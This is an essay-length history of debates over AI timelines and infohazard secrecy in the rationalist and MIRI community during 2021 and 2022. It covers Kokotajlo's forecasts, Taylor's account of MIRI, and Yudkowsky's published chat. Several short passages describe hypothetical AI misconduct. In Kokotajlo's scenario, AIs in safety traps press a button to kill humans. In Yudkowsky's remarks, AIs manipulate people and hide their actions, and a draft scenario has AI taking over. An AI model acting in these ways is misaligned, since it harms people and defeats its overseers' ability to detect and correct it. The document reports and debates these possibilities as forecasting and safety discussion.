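- Skunkworks generates engineering designs and tests them in very detailed simulations. An evolutionary search had already designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft this way.
- Neuromorph simulates a scanned human brain, filling in whatever the scan missed with random but biologically plausible detail. It then searches through 100,000 generations of 100,000 variants for one that learns.

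Kokotajlo then asked how likely it was that transformative AI would appear in this world by the end of 2020. He answered 90%, and would have said 99% if he had gone only by his own reasoning, because he could not think of any remotely plausible way for all five projects to fail. The question was a vivid way of asking whether 10³⁵ FLOPs would be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra's distribution implied an answer of about 50%.

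To turn an answer into a date, Kokotajlo kept the rest of Cotra's model. He estimated that someone who answered 80% should have a median of around 2040, about ten years earlier than hers. A rough calculation supports this. Raising the total probability below 10³⁵ from 50% to 80%, while keeping the shape of the curve, makes every smaller requirement 1.6 times as likely. The new median then falls where Cotra's forecast had reached about 31%. She gave 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050, which puts 31% in the early 2040s.

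By the same calculation, an answer of 90% brings the median forward by only about another year, so the thought experiment alone doesn't lead to a short timeline. Kokotajlo later said his median in 2021 was about 2029, so he must also have thought that far less than 10³⁵ FLOPs might be enough.

Readers argued about this step. In a *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, several thought the post mattered only if the world could soon get a trillion times more computation. Kokotajlo replied that he did not believe it could, and that his argument did not need it to, because he was changing one distribution inside Cotra's framework. A critic answered that the five projects were tailored to a trillionfold increase, so someone who began as a sceptic might accept that this much would suffice and still have no reason to think that much less would. Kokotajlo thought that a person who rules out the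 largest requirements should spread the probability they had given those requirements over all the smaller ones.

The calculation above follows Kokotajlo's rule. If the critic is right and the extra probability is concentrated just below 10³⁵, the median hardly moves. The post includes some material that counts against the critic, such as an estimate by the writer Gwern that a brain-sized language model would need only 10³⁰ FLOPs to predict text as well as a human, but Kokotajlo did not base his argument on it.

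Another reviewer complained that the examples were "too fun for their own good", because the numbers sound enormous but nobody knows what abilities would result. Kokotajlo said he had wanted to illustrate a trillion because it did not feel like a lot to him, only like a number. He conceded that he had spent little or no time arguing that the five projects would be transformative, though he thought existing scaling trends could support that argument.

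Neuromorph also faced the objection that apparently nobody had succeeded at a much smaller search of the same kind. A nematode worm has only 302 neurons, so searching through 100 generations of 100 worm brains would cost about $3. Kokotajlo thought worms were harder to simulate per neuron than people, but admitted he had not read enough of the research to say more. He still gave Neuromorph, his least promising project, better than even odds. He later added a list of ways he could be wrong, including perhaps a 20% chance that language models would stop improving with scale within the next six orders of magnitude.

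### The poll, and the people missing from the average

Kokotajlo polled his readers on the same question. He asked for their "inside view", meaning their answer based on their own understanding of the arguments, before adjusting for biases, unknown unknowns or disagreement from peers. He also asked what they believed all things considered. By his account, the inside views implied notably shorter timelines.

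Kokotajlo used this result later in 2021, in an argument with another LessWrong commenter that began over the word "short". He said that if people could call his view "short timelines", he should be able to call 20 years or more "long". Among people whose views he respected, median estimates ranged from about two to about forty years away. The commenter replied that the most comprehensive investigation, Cotra's, had a median 35 years away, and that surveys of machine-learning experts gave even later dates. The commenter did not think Kokotajlo's view was unreasonable, but objected to his presenting it as a consensus without evidence that others could check. To the commenter, this looked like the start of an information cascade, because they knew of almost no solid defence of short timelines, public or private.

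Kokotajlo denied that he was claiming a consensus. He offered to replace "short" and "long" with numbers, and his opponent accepted at once. In reply to the worry about cascades, he said he thought they made people's timelines longer, not shorter, because people deferred to a visible average that was itself too long. He offered the poll as one weak piece of evidence. As another, he reported that "people with <15 year timelines often don't say so in public", or are evasive about their arguments if they do, for infohazard reasons. He added that short timelines carried more stigma and that the broader public considered them crazier and weirder.

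Kokotajlo was right to call the poll weak, because it did not measure the effect of silence. When he moved from 99% to 90%, he was allowing for unknown unknowns and general caution as well as for other people's opinions. Only other people's opinions could carry a bias from public discussion into private belief. Someone who starts at 99% also has almost no room to move up, so any humility will make their timeline longer.

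The poll also missed some people. Kokotajlo later added a note to the post saying he had talked to various readers and found at least a few who answered below 80% to every version of the question, "contrary to what the poll would suggest". This was the one case where somebody checked who had not spoken up, and those people had longer timelines.

His testimony that people kept quiet is better evidence, since it agrees with what Pace had written in 2019. But silence skews the average only if people with short timelines keep quiet more often than people with long ones. Someone who expects AGI in sixty years has no secret to keep, but may also see little reason to write about it. Taylor in 2019 and Cotra in 2022 both described pressure within the field towards short timelines.

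Kokotajlo was therefore probably right that outsiders who read only the community's public writing would underestimate how many of its members expected AGI soon. It is much less clear that the members themselves, who heard each other's views in private, made the same mistake. Infohazard worries also cannot easily explain the surveys his opponent cited, since most machine-learning researchers did not belong to the community that had these worries.

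The reply also didn't answer the opponent's complaint that nobody could find a solid public defence of short timelines. If people were evasive about their arguments, that would only explain why. Kokotajlo had come closer than most to providing such a defence, and a reader who accepted his March post would expect AGI around 2040.

### A history of the next five years

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021. He had written it for a workshop on vignettes, which are concrete stories about how the future might go. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year. He thought most stories go wrong because the author picks the ending first. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had written "tales of doom" that people found helpful, but the tales had no dates or numbers, and Kokotajlo wanted his story to include them.

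In his forecast for 2022, the big AI companies have turned models that handle images as well as text into chatbots. People pay for the chatbots because they are fun, while intellectuals consider them shallow. Programmers begin to build bureaucracies of the kind he described in March, hoping for assistants that can shop online or make a website, but these don't work well yet.

"What 2026 Looks Like" describes a 2023 in which the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and companies earn the money back within a year or so. In this scenario, the hype is "insane" and investors pour money into start-ups, but most of the resulting apps still don't work. Almost half of the scenario's AI-risk community expects a point of no return by 2030.

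In 2024 nobody trains a substantially bigger model, and the hype fades. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs, while new factories ease the chip shortage. The AIs make dumb mistakes but do not cleverly deceive anyone, so no incident could serve as a fire alarm. The harm comes from propaganda, as governments, campaigns and companies train models to shift people's opinions.

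In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2025, an AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Developers have stopped competing to build the biggest model and instead let their models run for longer, in bureaucracies, before answering. Safety researchers set traps to see whether AIs will act treacherously. Some AIs press a button to kill all humans, but others refuse when the set-up is slightly different, and people shrug off the results because one can cherry-pick evidence for anything.

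In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI assistants finally become useful in 2026 and investors get wildly excited about them, but world economic growth does not speed up. The internet has split into four territories, one each for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, all with their own censorship and propaganda. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, which have learned to discuss their own feelings in whatever way their makers and users reward.

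The story stops there, with no AGI and no catastrophe. Kokotajlo wrote that he was posting the first five years to get feedback for writing 2027 and beyond, and that he meant to continue until he reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." He expected events to diverge quickly from his account. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce their own equally detailed story from 2021 that had turned out more accurate.

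Kokotajlo never finished the story, and explained why in a review he added to the post after ChatGPT appeared. In his draft of 2027, AI takes over, which he had found difficult and confusing to write, and he wanted to publish the rest first. He also said in the review that his median had been about 2029, and that the story should have continued to a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He said this because he thought many readers with timelines of 20 years or more had found the story about right without noticing that such a world would be on the verge of something drastic.

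The most widely read short-timeline text of 2021 thus left out both the author's date for AGI and what he thought would come after the years it covered. He did not cite infohazards as a reason for the omissions, and he had been open about having short timelines. By the time of the review, he had worked at OpenAI and his timelines had become somewhat shorter. He attributed the change mostly to public information, not to what he had seen inside the company.

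Kokotajlo also recalled, years later, that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 had told him the post seemed about right. If so, they privately held expectations that most outsiders would have found wild, which supports his claim about silence. But they may not have shared his date, since he guessed that many readers with much longer timelines had also found the story about right.

### How the story has scored

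The story's success led Kokotajlo to write *AI 2027* (2025), a dated scenario with several co-authors that continues to superintelligence.

The most systematic check of the 2021 story is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which appeared on LessWrong that February. The grader picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and scored each for correctness and difficulty:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
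|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The last two totals in the post's bottom row, 8 and 6, are added up incorrectly.) The average score for correctness was 1.43 out of 2. Isaac Asimov scored 0.82 on the same scale, although his predictions looked an average of 36 years ahead. The grader thought Kokotajlo's technical predictions were better than his social ones and that he had, if anything, underestimated what AI could do.

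Two of the least accurate predictions were that the hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would end the chip shortage. The grader counted seven new factories that opened between 2022 and 2024, of which three seemed able to make chips useful for AI and none could make the most advanced ones.

These scores are one person's judgement after about an hour's work, and the grader changed several after talking to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Alexander, another co-author, was more generous. He wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then listed exceptions: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than 2024, an AI played Diplomacy well three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted wave of propaganda did not arrive.

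In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the whole story with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk and called it "frighteningly accurate". She credited him with predicting the revenue of 2023, the shift to running models for longer, and the arrival of useful assistants in 2026. The bureaucracies he described closely resemble what developers now call agent frameworks. He had even underestimated the use of chatbots, predicting hundreds of millions of users when, by his later estimate, there were billions.

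They agreed that Kokotajlo had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories, and that the internet had not split into separate territories. He thought he had "basically missed" on propaganda, though he was unsure how much of it goes undetected. He had also wrongly expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web-research problems instead. An AI called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, but its human opponents did not know they were playing against a machine.

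The graders disagreed about one important prediction for 2024, "We don't see anything substantially bigger". The 2025 evaluation listed it among Kokotajlo's most impressive calls, while Collier counted it as partly wrong because companies did train some bigger models that year. Several of his predictions are loose enough for graders to disagree, and he told Collier that those about chip factories were too vague to score properly. He also thought he had been lucky to get so many of the exact years right.

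Even by a strict standard, Kokotajlo probably foresaw the course of the technology unusually well, and some years before most people were paying attention. It is less clear how much this supports his timeline. Nobody seems to have answered his challenge with a rival story in 2021, so there is little to compare his with. His story also describes fairly steady progress, which someone with a median of 2045 could have predicted too. Nobody can yet grade the prediction that set him apart, the takeover in his unpublished draft about 2027.

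## The October 2021 argument over whether discussing timelines speeds up AI

Kokotajlo had said that people with short timelines often kept quiet because of infohazards. In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described hearing that reasoning from colleagues. Her essay *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) appeared on LessWrong after a former member of another organisation, Leverage Research, wrote about the psychological harm she had suffered there. Most of Taylor's essay is about similar harm, but a few passages concern timelines. In one, she wrote that people had discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would be developed, because they thought a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous.

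### What Taylor reported

Pace had said that the silence about timelines began at the Asilomar conference in early 2017. Taylor heard another attendee there mention a "short timelines bug" that was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently convincing people that human-level AGI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect AGI sooner. One person noticed that his timelines only ever got shorter, and decided to make the whole change at once. MIRI then became very secretive and told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on.

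Taylor disagreed with her colleagues about when AGI was likely to come. Someone in the community told her that she could only doubt it would come soon if she believed she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing. Others tried to persuade her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract and without mentioning any new algorithm.

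She doesn't say what date her post would have given, but it would presumably have been later than the dates her colleagues had in mind. A post arguing that AGI is far away seems unlikely to start a race. The people who discouraged her may have feared the replies more than the post, since anyone trying to prove her wrong would have had to explain why they expected AGI soon. Kokotajlo thought that secrecy mostly hid short timelines from the public, but in this case it silenced someone who doubted them.

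Taylor returned to the subject on 18 December in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). She wrote that people at MIRI had constantly encouraged her to think very carefully about the harm that publishing anything about AI could do, including when it would arrive, but that nobody had encouraged her to think as carefully about the benefits of publishing or the harm of concealment. This is slightly milder than the October claim, because urging someone to consider the risks of a post is not quite the same as urging them not to write it.

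By her account, Nate Soares, who was her boss, also told her that the pieces needed to make AGI probably already existed and that someone only had to put them together. He wouldn't say how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. Soares replied that he had not meant to call this probable, and had not believed that either of them was likely to produce a workable design.

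### Who disputed her account

Taylor had a psychotic breakdown in October 2017, a few months after leaving MIRI, and argued that the atmosphere there had contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected that she had left out the influence of Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become one of its critics. By December his comment had a score of 382, while her essay's score had fallen from above 200 to 61. Taylor answered that Vassar had been a minor influence. This dispute took up much of the discussion, but it has little bearing on whether anyone discouraged her from writing about timelines.

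Soares's criticism is more relevant. In October he wrote that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that she had misunderstood him in several conversations. He was blunter in December, when he commented on her second essay that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He replied only to passages that cited him personally, and Taylor did not name the people who she said had discouraged her post, so his not denying that claim is only weak evidence for it.

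Another commenter had come to think that any summary Taylor gave of someone else's words probably misinterpreted them. That warning applies here because she paraphrased the advice. A third critic went through *Occupational Infohazards* at length, but on timelines objected only to her use of a remark by Yudkowsky. Taylor had cited him as saying that voicing timelines is "not great for one's mental health", and the critic pointed out that he had said this about the timelines themselves. The critic was right about the grammar, but Yudkowsky had also written that he worried it might be unwise to voice his feelings, because other people seemed to have "weaker immune systems" than his. This is one of the few cases in which someone gave readers' mental health as a reason for holding something back, though he held back his feelings rather than a date.

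None of these critics denied that people had discouraged Taylor from publishing an estimate. Pace had reported similar advice in 2019, and named MIRI as one of the organisations he meant. So Taylor's claim is probably true in substance, although whoever gave the advice may have put it more gently.

### Would anyone defend the advice?

One reader of the October essay quoted the sentence about the blog post and asked whether anyone believed the argument or wanted to defend it. The reader strongly suspected that public discussion among rationalists and alignment researchers had a negligible effect on when AGI would arrive. But it could help those researchers reason about something very relevant to their work.

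One commenter answered, "I kind of believe this, but it's not a huge effect." The commenter thought that discussion of short timelines had influenced research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, data and training computation. That research had influenced OpenAI's decision to scale its models aggressively, which sped up progress "by a decent amount". The commenter found this plausible because the community was so close to some of the world's best AI laboratories.

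A sceptic replied that this might have been a good reason for caution on LessWrong in 2017, but not in 2021, because "the horse has left the barn". By then OpenAI had published GPT-3, and anyone could read about the scaling hypothesis. The defender countered that most AI companies still did not take the hypothesis seriously, so a new post could draw more researchers and money into scaling. Somebody else wrote that "there could be more than one horse". The defender likewise argued that the scaling hypothesis was only one of many important ideas about how to build AGI, and that the others might still be secret.

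Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* gives some support to the claim about the companies. Two years after the GPT-3 paper appeared, he recalled that it had met with "much scoffing" at the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains on benchmarks. But he was describing the reaction in 2020, and opinion had changed a great deal by the time he wrote.

A second person who believed the argument gave an example from music. In about 2014, this commenter realised that a song displayed as a chart of its frequencies is basically an image, so existing tools for altering images might also work on songs. The first similar paper that the commenter knew of came out in 2018. A post in 2014 might have led to such work sooner, but the idea might also have been bad, or nobody might have acted on it. The commenter suspected that few people were looking for such ideas in music, because the companies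 that owned large libraries of recordings wanted to stay on good terms with musicians. Far more people were trying to improve AI in general, so an unpublished idea about AGI would probably not have stayed undiscovered for as long.

Nobody in the exchange defended the advice as Taylor had reported it. Both of these commenters accepted that talking could speed up AI, but neither concluded that people should keep quiet. The defender guessed that the benefits of public discussion outweighed the costs, but thought it would not be crazy to conclude the opposite and wanted people to think hard about the trade-off. The second commenter was "much less certain" that the net effect favoured silence. The more dangerous an idea seems, the more useful it is to have somebody check it. If someone believes that combining X and Y would produce unsafe AGI, it matters a great deal whether they are right, because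 if they are wrong there may be five more years to prepare.

Elsewhere, an effective altruist took a harder line. They thought it had been "very unethical" to do anything that risked convincing more people of the scaling hypothesis while it was still a secret. By that standard, anyone who guessed early that scaling would work should have kept quiet, even if OpenAI seemed certain to reveal it anyway.

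### What would show that a forum moved a laboratory

The defender claims that discussion had some effect on the research and that the research had some effect on OpenAI. Even if both are true, the combined effect could be small. Suppose, for illustration, that the research reached its results a year early, that discussion was responsible for a tenth of that year, and that OpenAI would have scaled its models a third as fast without the results. Forum discussion could then have sped up OpenAI's scaling by a few weeks.

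The thread contained no good evidence for the first step, such as a researcher who had worked on scaling laws saying that a particular post or conversation had prompted the work, or, better still, a planning document from the time. Nor did it identify a laboratory that changed direction soon after an influential post and before its own experiments supported the change, which would have been weaker evidence. The defender did say that over the years they had raised their estimate of how many important people in AI read LessWrong. That makes influence possible, but people read many things that don't change their plans, and those who already believed in scaling had more reason than others to read about it.

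Jones's July 2020 post about an AI overhang and Cotra's report that September came too late to have led OpenAI to train GPT-3. OpenAI had already published its main paper on scaling laws in January and described GPT-3 in May. If discussion of timelines did influence the decision to train GPT-3, most of that discussion must have taken place in 2019 or earlier, when many well-informed people were avoiding the subject in public.

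Private conversation therefore seems the more likely route. Members of the community met AI company staff at conferences, and Taylor had gathered, apparently second-hand, that a prominent researcher was going around convincing people that AGI was close. If such conversations did speed up OpenAI's work, silence on LessWrong had not prevented it, and had only kept the arguments from people outside those conversations, some of whom might have found mistakes in the arguments.

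The claim that most companies still ignored scaling in late 2021 also weakens the argument it was meant to support. There were companies left to convince, but they had already had more than a year to read the GPT-3 paper, Gwern's essays and Jones's post, so one more post was unlikely to persuade them. The sceptic made this point, and the defender agreed that marginal discussion did not make a big difference.

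### Giving a date without the reasons

The sceptic thought the advice confused two kinds of statement. Saying "timelines are short" on LessWrong seemed harmless. Saying "timelines are short because the path to AGI is such-and-such" might not be, in either of two cases:

- The path is an obscure line of research.
- The path is well known but not widely accepted, as the scaling hypothesis was, and the post adds new evidence or good new arguments for it.

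The sceptic saw no real problem outside these cases, and explained the wider silence by suggesting that people who can't safely justify their timelines may hesitate to bring the subject up at all.

Another reader doubted that the dangerous cases were common. The reader argued that you could reveal a path to AGI only if you knew quite precisely what it was. If you could see it that clearly, other people would probably stumble on it soon, and timelines would be very short whatever you said. This argument doesn't rule out a discovery that would take others several years to repeat, as the music example may have done. But it fits what Taylor said about Soares, who had declined to explain how the pieces of AGI might go together and later said he had had no workable design to reveal.

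The sceptic made one exception for bare dates. A famous AI researcher or a politician might contribute to a worldwide race by writing in a prominent newspaper that a focused project could build AGI today. A date without reasons persuades readers only if they trust the person who gives it, so a bare date becomes riskier as more people believe it. An unknown LessWrong user who writes only "2030" will not start a race, but will not convince anyone to prepare for AGI either. If Yudkowsky or the head of a large foundation gives the same year, people may act on it, including some in companies and governments.

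A date given without reasons is still useful to colleagues who trust each other, because they can compare dates and find out that they disagree. Taylor's colleagues could have allowed her to do this in public. But a reader who wants to know whether the date is right needs the reasons for it, and the sceptic's second case covers some of the best ones available in 2021. Kokotajlo's thought experiment about a trillion times more computation offered new arguments for a well-known path that many people still rejected. The rule, applied strictly, would have made the thought experiment suspect but allowed a post that named an early year without arguing for it.

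## MIRI publishes its private conversations, November 2021 to March 2022

Between November 2021 and March 2022, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI published long records of their private conversations about AGI. Readers learned that he expected AGI to kill everyone, and why, but he still declined to say when he expected it to arrive.

### The failed research programme

MIRI began to publish these conversations after giving up its main line of research. In 2017 it had started trying to build new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the machine-learning methods most of the field used. It kept most of this work secret under the policy it announced in 2018. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know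 whether they had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other proposals for alignment, and some staff were leaving.

They lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly "given our sense of how far off AGI may be". Soares did not say how far off that was. A reader could infer that he thought AGI was too close for a slow project, but that might have meant ten years or thirty. The summary in MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said only that the institute had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back.

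The failure gave MIRI a reason to speak more openly. A staff member explained on LessWrong that the institute was now less confident about which path would lead to a good future, and thought success was more likely if the wider community had more candid conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to share their views, since they were no longer concentrating on their own alignment research. This explanation doesn't imply that MIRI had stopped believing in information hazards.

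### The anonymous chat

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky invited a group of people to question him in an online chat room. He said he wanted to learn what they actually thought, and asked them not to raise objections they only imagined someone else might have. His messages carried his name, while everyone else appeared as "Anonymous", with nothing to show whether two messages came from the same person. Neither he nor MIRI would know who had sent them. He asked the invitees not to share the link, but told them MIRI might publish parts of the conversation.

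In November 2021, MIRI published a transcript of a private conversation under the title *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. It called the transcript "partially redacted and lightly edited" and did not say what it had removed. The only invitee it named was Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had said he did not mind being named.

One invitee asked how Yudkowsky would redirect researchers if he could dictate their work. He said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a miracle, by which he meant some fact that contradicted his picture of the problem, and prepare to take advantage of it. He described this as trying to die with more dignity, and made that phrase the theme of a post the following April.

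He thought the main difficulty was technical. In his scenario, DeepMind builds AGI first, others build or steal it within three months to two years, and sooner or later somebody runs it at a lethal level of power. To prevent this, the first group would need an AGI that was powerful enough to stop everyone else and that they could trust, and he thought aligning such a system would take longer than they had. He said almost everybody in the alignment field was avoiding the hard problems, and more money would just produce more low-quality work.

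Several invitees were less pessimistic. One thought designers would notice an AI trying to manipulate people and correct the fault while the system was still weak. Yudkowsky replied that a correction made at a safe level of intelligence would probably fail at a higher one, where the system could also hide what it was doing. Another said that people solve big problems by solving many small ones, and Yudkowsky guessed that this person expected AGI later than he did. Omohundro hoped to use mathematical proof to keep AI systems within safe limits. Yudkowsky answered that what anyone could prove about a neural network's huge arrays of numbers had no bearing on whether it would kill people.

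Andrew Critch, another AI-risk researcher, reminded Yudkowsky that gloom can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who think AGI projects can't cooperate won't try to. Yudkowsky passed this on in a preface, adding that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, seemed like people who would rather cooperate than destroy the world. Critch's worry about publishing a gloomy outlook would apply equally if AGI were fifty years away.

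### Soares's 85%

The invitees said little about when AGI would arrive. MIRI therefore opened the transcript with a passage by Soares, taken from his comments on a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%, and gave six reasons:

- The gap between the AI of 1970 and the AI of 2021 was plausibly larger than the gap that remained.
- Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers couldn't recognise images, play Go or help programmers. Now they could, and the barriers that people still named were mostly intangible.
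- When a technology is very far away, experts can point to specific obstacles. AI had passed that stage a few years before, although a technology that is close may look much like one that is a little further off.
- He knew of no project on the brink of AGI, but wouldn't be all that shocked to learn of one. The news might come in 20 years, or 10, or 2.
- Models like Cotra's seemed conservative to him. He thought AGI could need less computation than a brain, and that new insights might matter a good deal over 50 years.
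- Recent progress had been fast. When he tried to adjust his beliefs so that progress surprised him equally often in both directions, he ended up expecting a lot more of it.

None of these reasons points to a line of research that might lead to AGI, so all of them would have passed the test the sceptic proposed on LessWrong in October.

Soares was much more confident than Karnofsky, but his forecast is compatible with very different views about short timelines. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, 85% by 2070 would imply even odds by about 2039. Somebody who thought AGI almost impossible before 2045 could also say 85%. Soares did not hold that view, since he thought AGI was possible within two years, but he gave no probability for any of the nearer dates.

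### Asking laboratories to publish less

In the same chat Yudkowsky argued that AI laboratories should reveal much less of their work. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers have an incentive to use up. A researcher who announces a result earns more status and a better salary than one who keeps it quiet, and can gain still more by publishing a paper, then the code, then the trained model, but each step leaves less time before AGI.

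Yudkowsky thought it futile to ask everyone to act against their incentives, so he wanted laboratories to change those incentives. He wished that DeepMind in particular would let its researchers leave discoveries unpublished and still be promoted. He also wanted small groups to keep their work secret from most of their colleagues. If 150 employees knew an idea, he thought, some would chat about it over a beer with outsiders present, and others might copy the code once things visibly started to go wrong.

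He also thought secrecy had to begin early. If a laboratory waited until a system was obviously going to scale to AGI, almost everything needed to build it would already be public, and a competitor would need only about three more months. He said the idea of "open AI" sounded to him like the worst possible strategy.

One invitee thought the sort of closed group he wanted was quite feasible, because DeepMind and OpenAI did not seem to publish everything, finding five trustworthy people seemed possible, and money could buy the computation. After the transcript came out, a LessWrong reader objected that nobody yet knew how to align an AI even in theory, with unlimited computation, and saw no reason to be secretive about that problem. The reader argued that more people would make more progress on it, and that AI developers would be more likely to use the answer. Secrecy made sense, the reader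 thought, only for someone who meant to solve alignment and build AGI alone.

This is a good argument for open work on alignment theory, and it counts against MIRI's own secrecy policy more than against the advice to DeepMind. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about results that make AI more capable, and the reader agreed there were reasons to keep such a breakthrough secret. His advice was also consistent with publishing the transcript, because reading that the situation is grim doesn't teach anyone how to build AGI.

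### Doubts about public fear

An invitee asked whether it was hopeless to try to make the public so afraid of AGI research that every project would struggle to continue. Yudkowsky asked what good a delay of three months or two years would do if everyone died at the end of it. He said fear might also block a project that could have made use of a miracle. Or people might decide that the government were the good guys and should build AGI, and he thought a government project would be much more hopeless than DeepMind.

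One reply was that public opposition to genetically modifying humans must have delayed that research by more than three months. Another was that fear might block a useful project, but that this was far from certain. Yudkowsky said he did not want to dismiss the whole strategy, but he had not heard how it would lead to victory. He thought the public had opposed every form of human genetic modification, good or bad, and driven the science into other countries. He also thought opportunistic officials might use fear of AI to argue that "We must have Our AGI first".

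That is the attention-hazard argument, applied to alarm instead of excitement. It may be right about officials, but a delay could still help. Yudkowsky asked what a delay would achieve, but he also said that even after a miracle the work would take some minimum time, so two more years could decide whether anyone finished it. He gave the delay little value because he thought a miracle so unlikely, and the invitees who were more hopeful about alignment had reason to value the delay more.

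MIRI later moved closer to the invitees' view. In its January 2024 strategy update, it wrote that its past outreach had mostly been to technical audiences who might do relevant research. After ChatGPT's release, it found that the public and policymakers took extinction risk more seriously than it had expected and that their responses were "pretty reasonable". It then began working for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In November 2021 it was still writing for readers who might find a technical solution, which probably explains how it could publish such a frightening outlook while its co-founder doubted that public fear would help.

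### Yudkowsky declines to name a year

On 1 December Yudkowsky posted *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Open Philanthropy about Cotra's report. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computation AGI needs at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but he thinks they know almost nothing about the other two.

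His main precedent was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 estimated the computing power of the human brain and predicted AGI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Moravec's date for the supercomputers was off by only two years, but AGI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had picked a different biological quantity and repeated the mistake. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He expected researchers to find methods that used computation quite differently from anything in her model. He also noted that AI forecasts tend to fall thirty years in the future, as hers had.

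Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, which supports his complaint about unmeasured knowledge. But a commenter on the post defended her approach well, pointing out that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour going into AI by only a few. A forecaster therefore had reason to model computation most carefully.

Yudkowsky also had his imaginary opponents object that if Cotra's estimate was too poor to serve even as a rough upper limit, he couldn't also call it predictably too late. He conceded that there was "some justice to that." He replied that her method gave very little information about when AGI would arrive, and that his own model of AI was his reason for thinking her dates were probably too late.

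A character called Humbali then asks Yudkowsky whether his timelines are shorter than Open Philanthropy's. Yudkowsky answers that he considers naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he fears the numbers would be stupider than the intuitions. He also worries about mental health, a concern that Taylor and her critic argued over later that month. But he acknowledges that his behaviour seems to reveal a distribution with a median "well before 2050".

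Neither of these reasons concerns starting a race or revealing a path to AGI, but elsewhere in the dialogue he gave a reason of that kind for keeping quiet about techniques. He mentioned mixture-of-experts, which trains a large network in smaller pieces, as an example of how methods might improve. He said he would not have called attention to it if he had thought it promising, because he did not want to shorten timelines. Under that policy, readers would hear only about techniques he expected to fail. He misjudged mixture-of-experts, which many large language models now use, but Google had been working on it for years, so his mention of it can hardly have mattered.

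His fear that a stated number would corrupt his thinking is harder to assess. His opponents in the dialogue ask why he needn't defend his own median, since his distribution must have one. He agrees that never having worked it out is no excuse. He answers that a model good enough to produce a year like 2050 should also yield bold predictions about the near future, whereas someone relying on intuition should admit that they are unlikely to be good at timing. This position is consistent, but it allowed him to tell Cotra that her date was too late without offering one she could test.

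He had predicted specific years in the past. The dialogue quotes his 1999 statement that 2020 was the most realistic estimate for the arrival of transcendent AI, and mentions a T-shirt on which he had sprayed "Singularity 2005". He did not give these failed predictions as his reason for no longer naming years.

LessWrong users were still arguing years later about whether Yudkowsky had made a prediction. One thought it bad manners for him to criticise other people's clear predictions when he had published none. Another replied that "well before 2050" clearly meant a median of 2045 at the latest, and more like 2040. Yudkowsky had committed himself to AGI arriving well before 2050, but his words fit a median of either 2028 or 2040, and those dates would lead to different advice for a student deciding whether to begin a doctorate.

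### How readers responded

LessWrong users responded quickly to the September chat, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. By 16 November, they had posted a long analysis, a reply to that analysis and a "positive case" for aligning AI built with existing methods. In the comments, one reader typed a scream, then said they would be at the office, thinking about how to make progress fast enough. Another mostly agreed that things looked bad but thought so much gloom was counterproductive, because there was still useful work to do and much of its value lay in buying time. On the EA Forum, someone suggested paying the world's best mathematicians $5 million each to spend a year on the problem.

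Demaree (2021), in *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, assumed for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky was right and asked what should follow. He guessed that the world spent $100 million a year on alignment research and that progress grew with the square root of spending. Spending twenty times as much would then achieve in five years what would otherwise take 22. He suggested slowing AGI down by persuading OpenAI, tightening American export controls, and treating violations of research norms somewhat as the United States treats the spread of nuclear weapons. He also proposed using public opinion, though he called it "a dangerous instrument".

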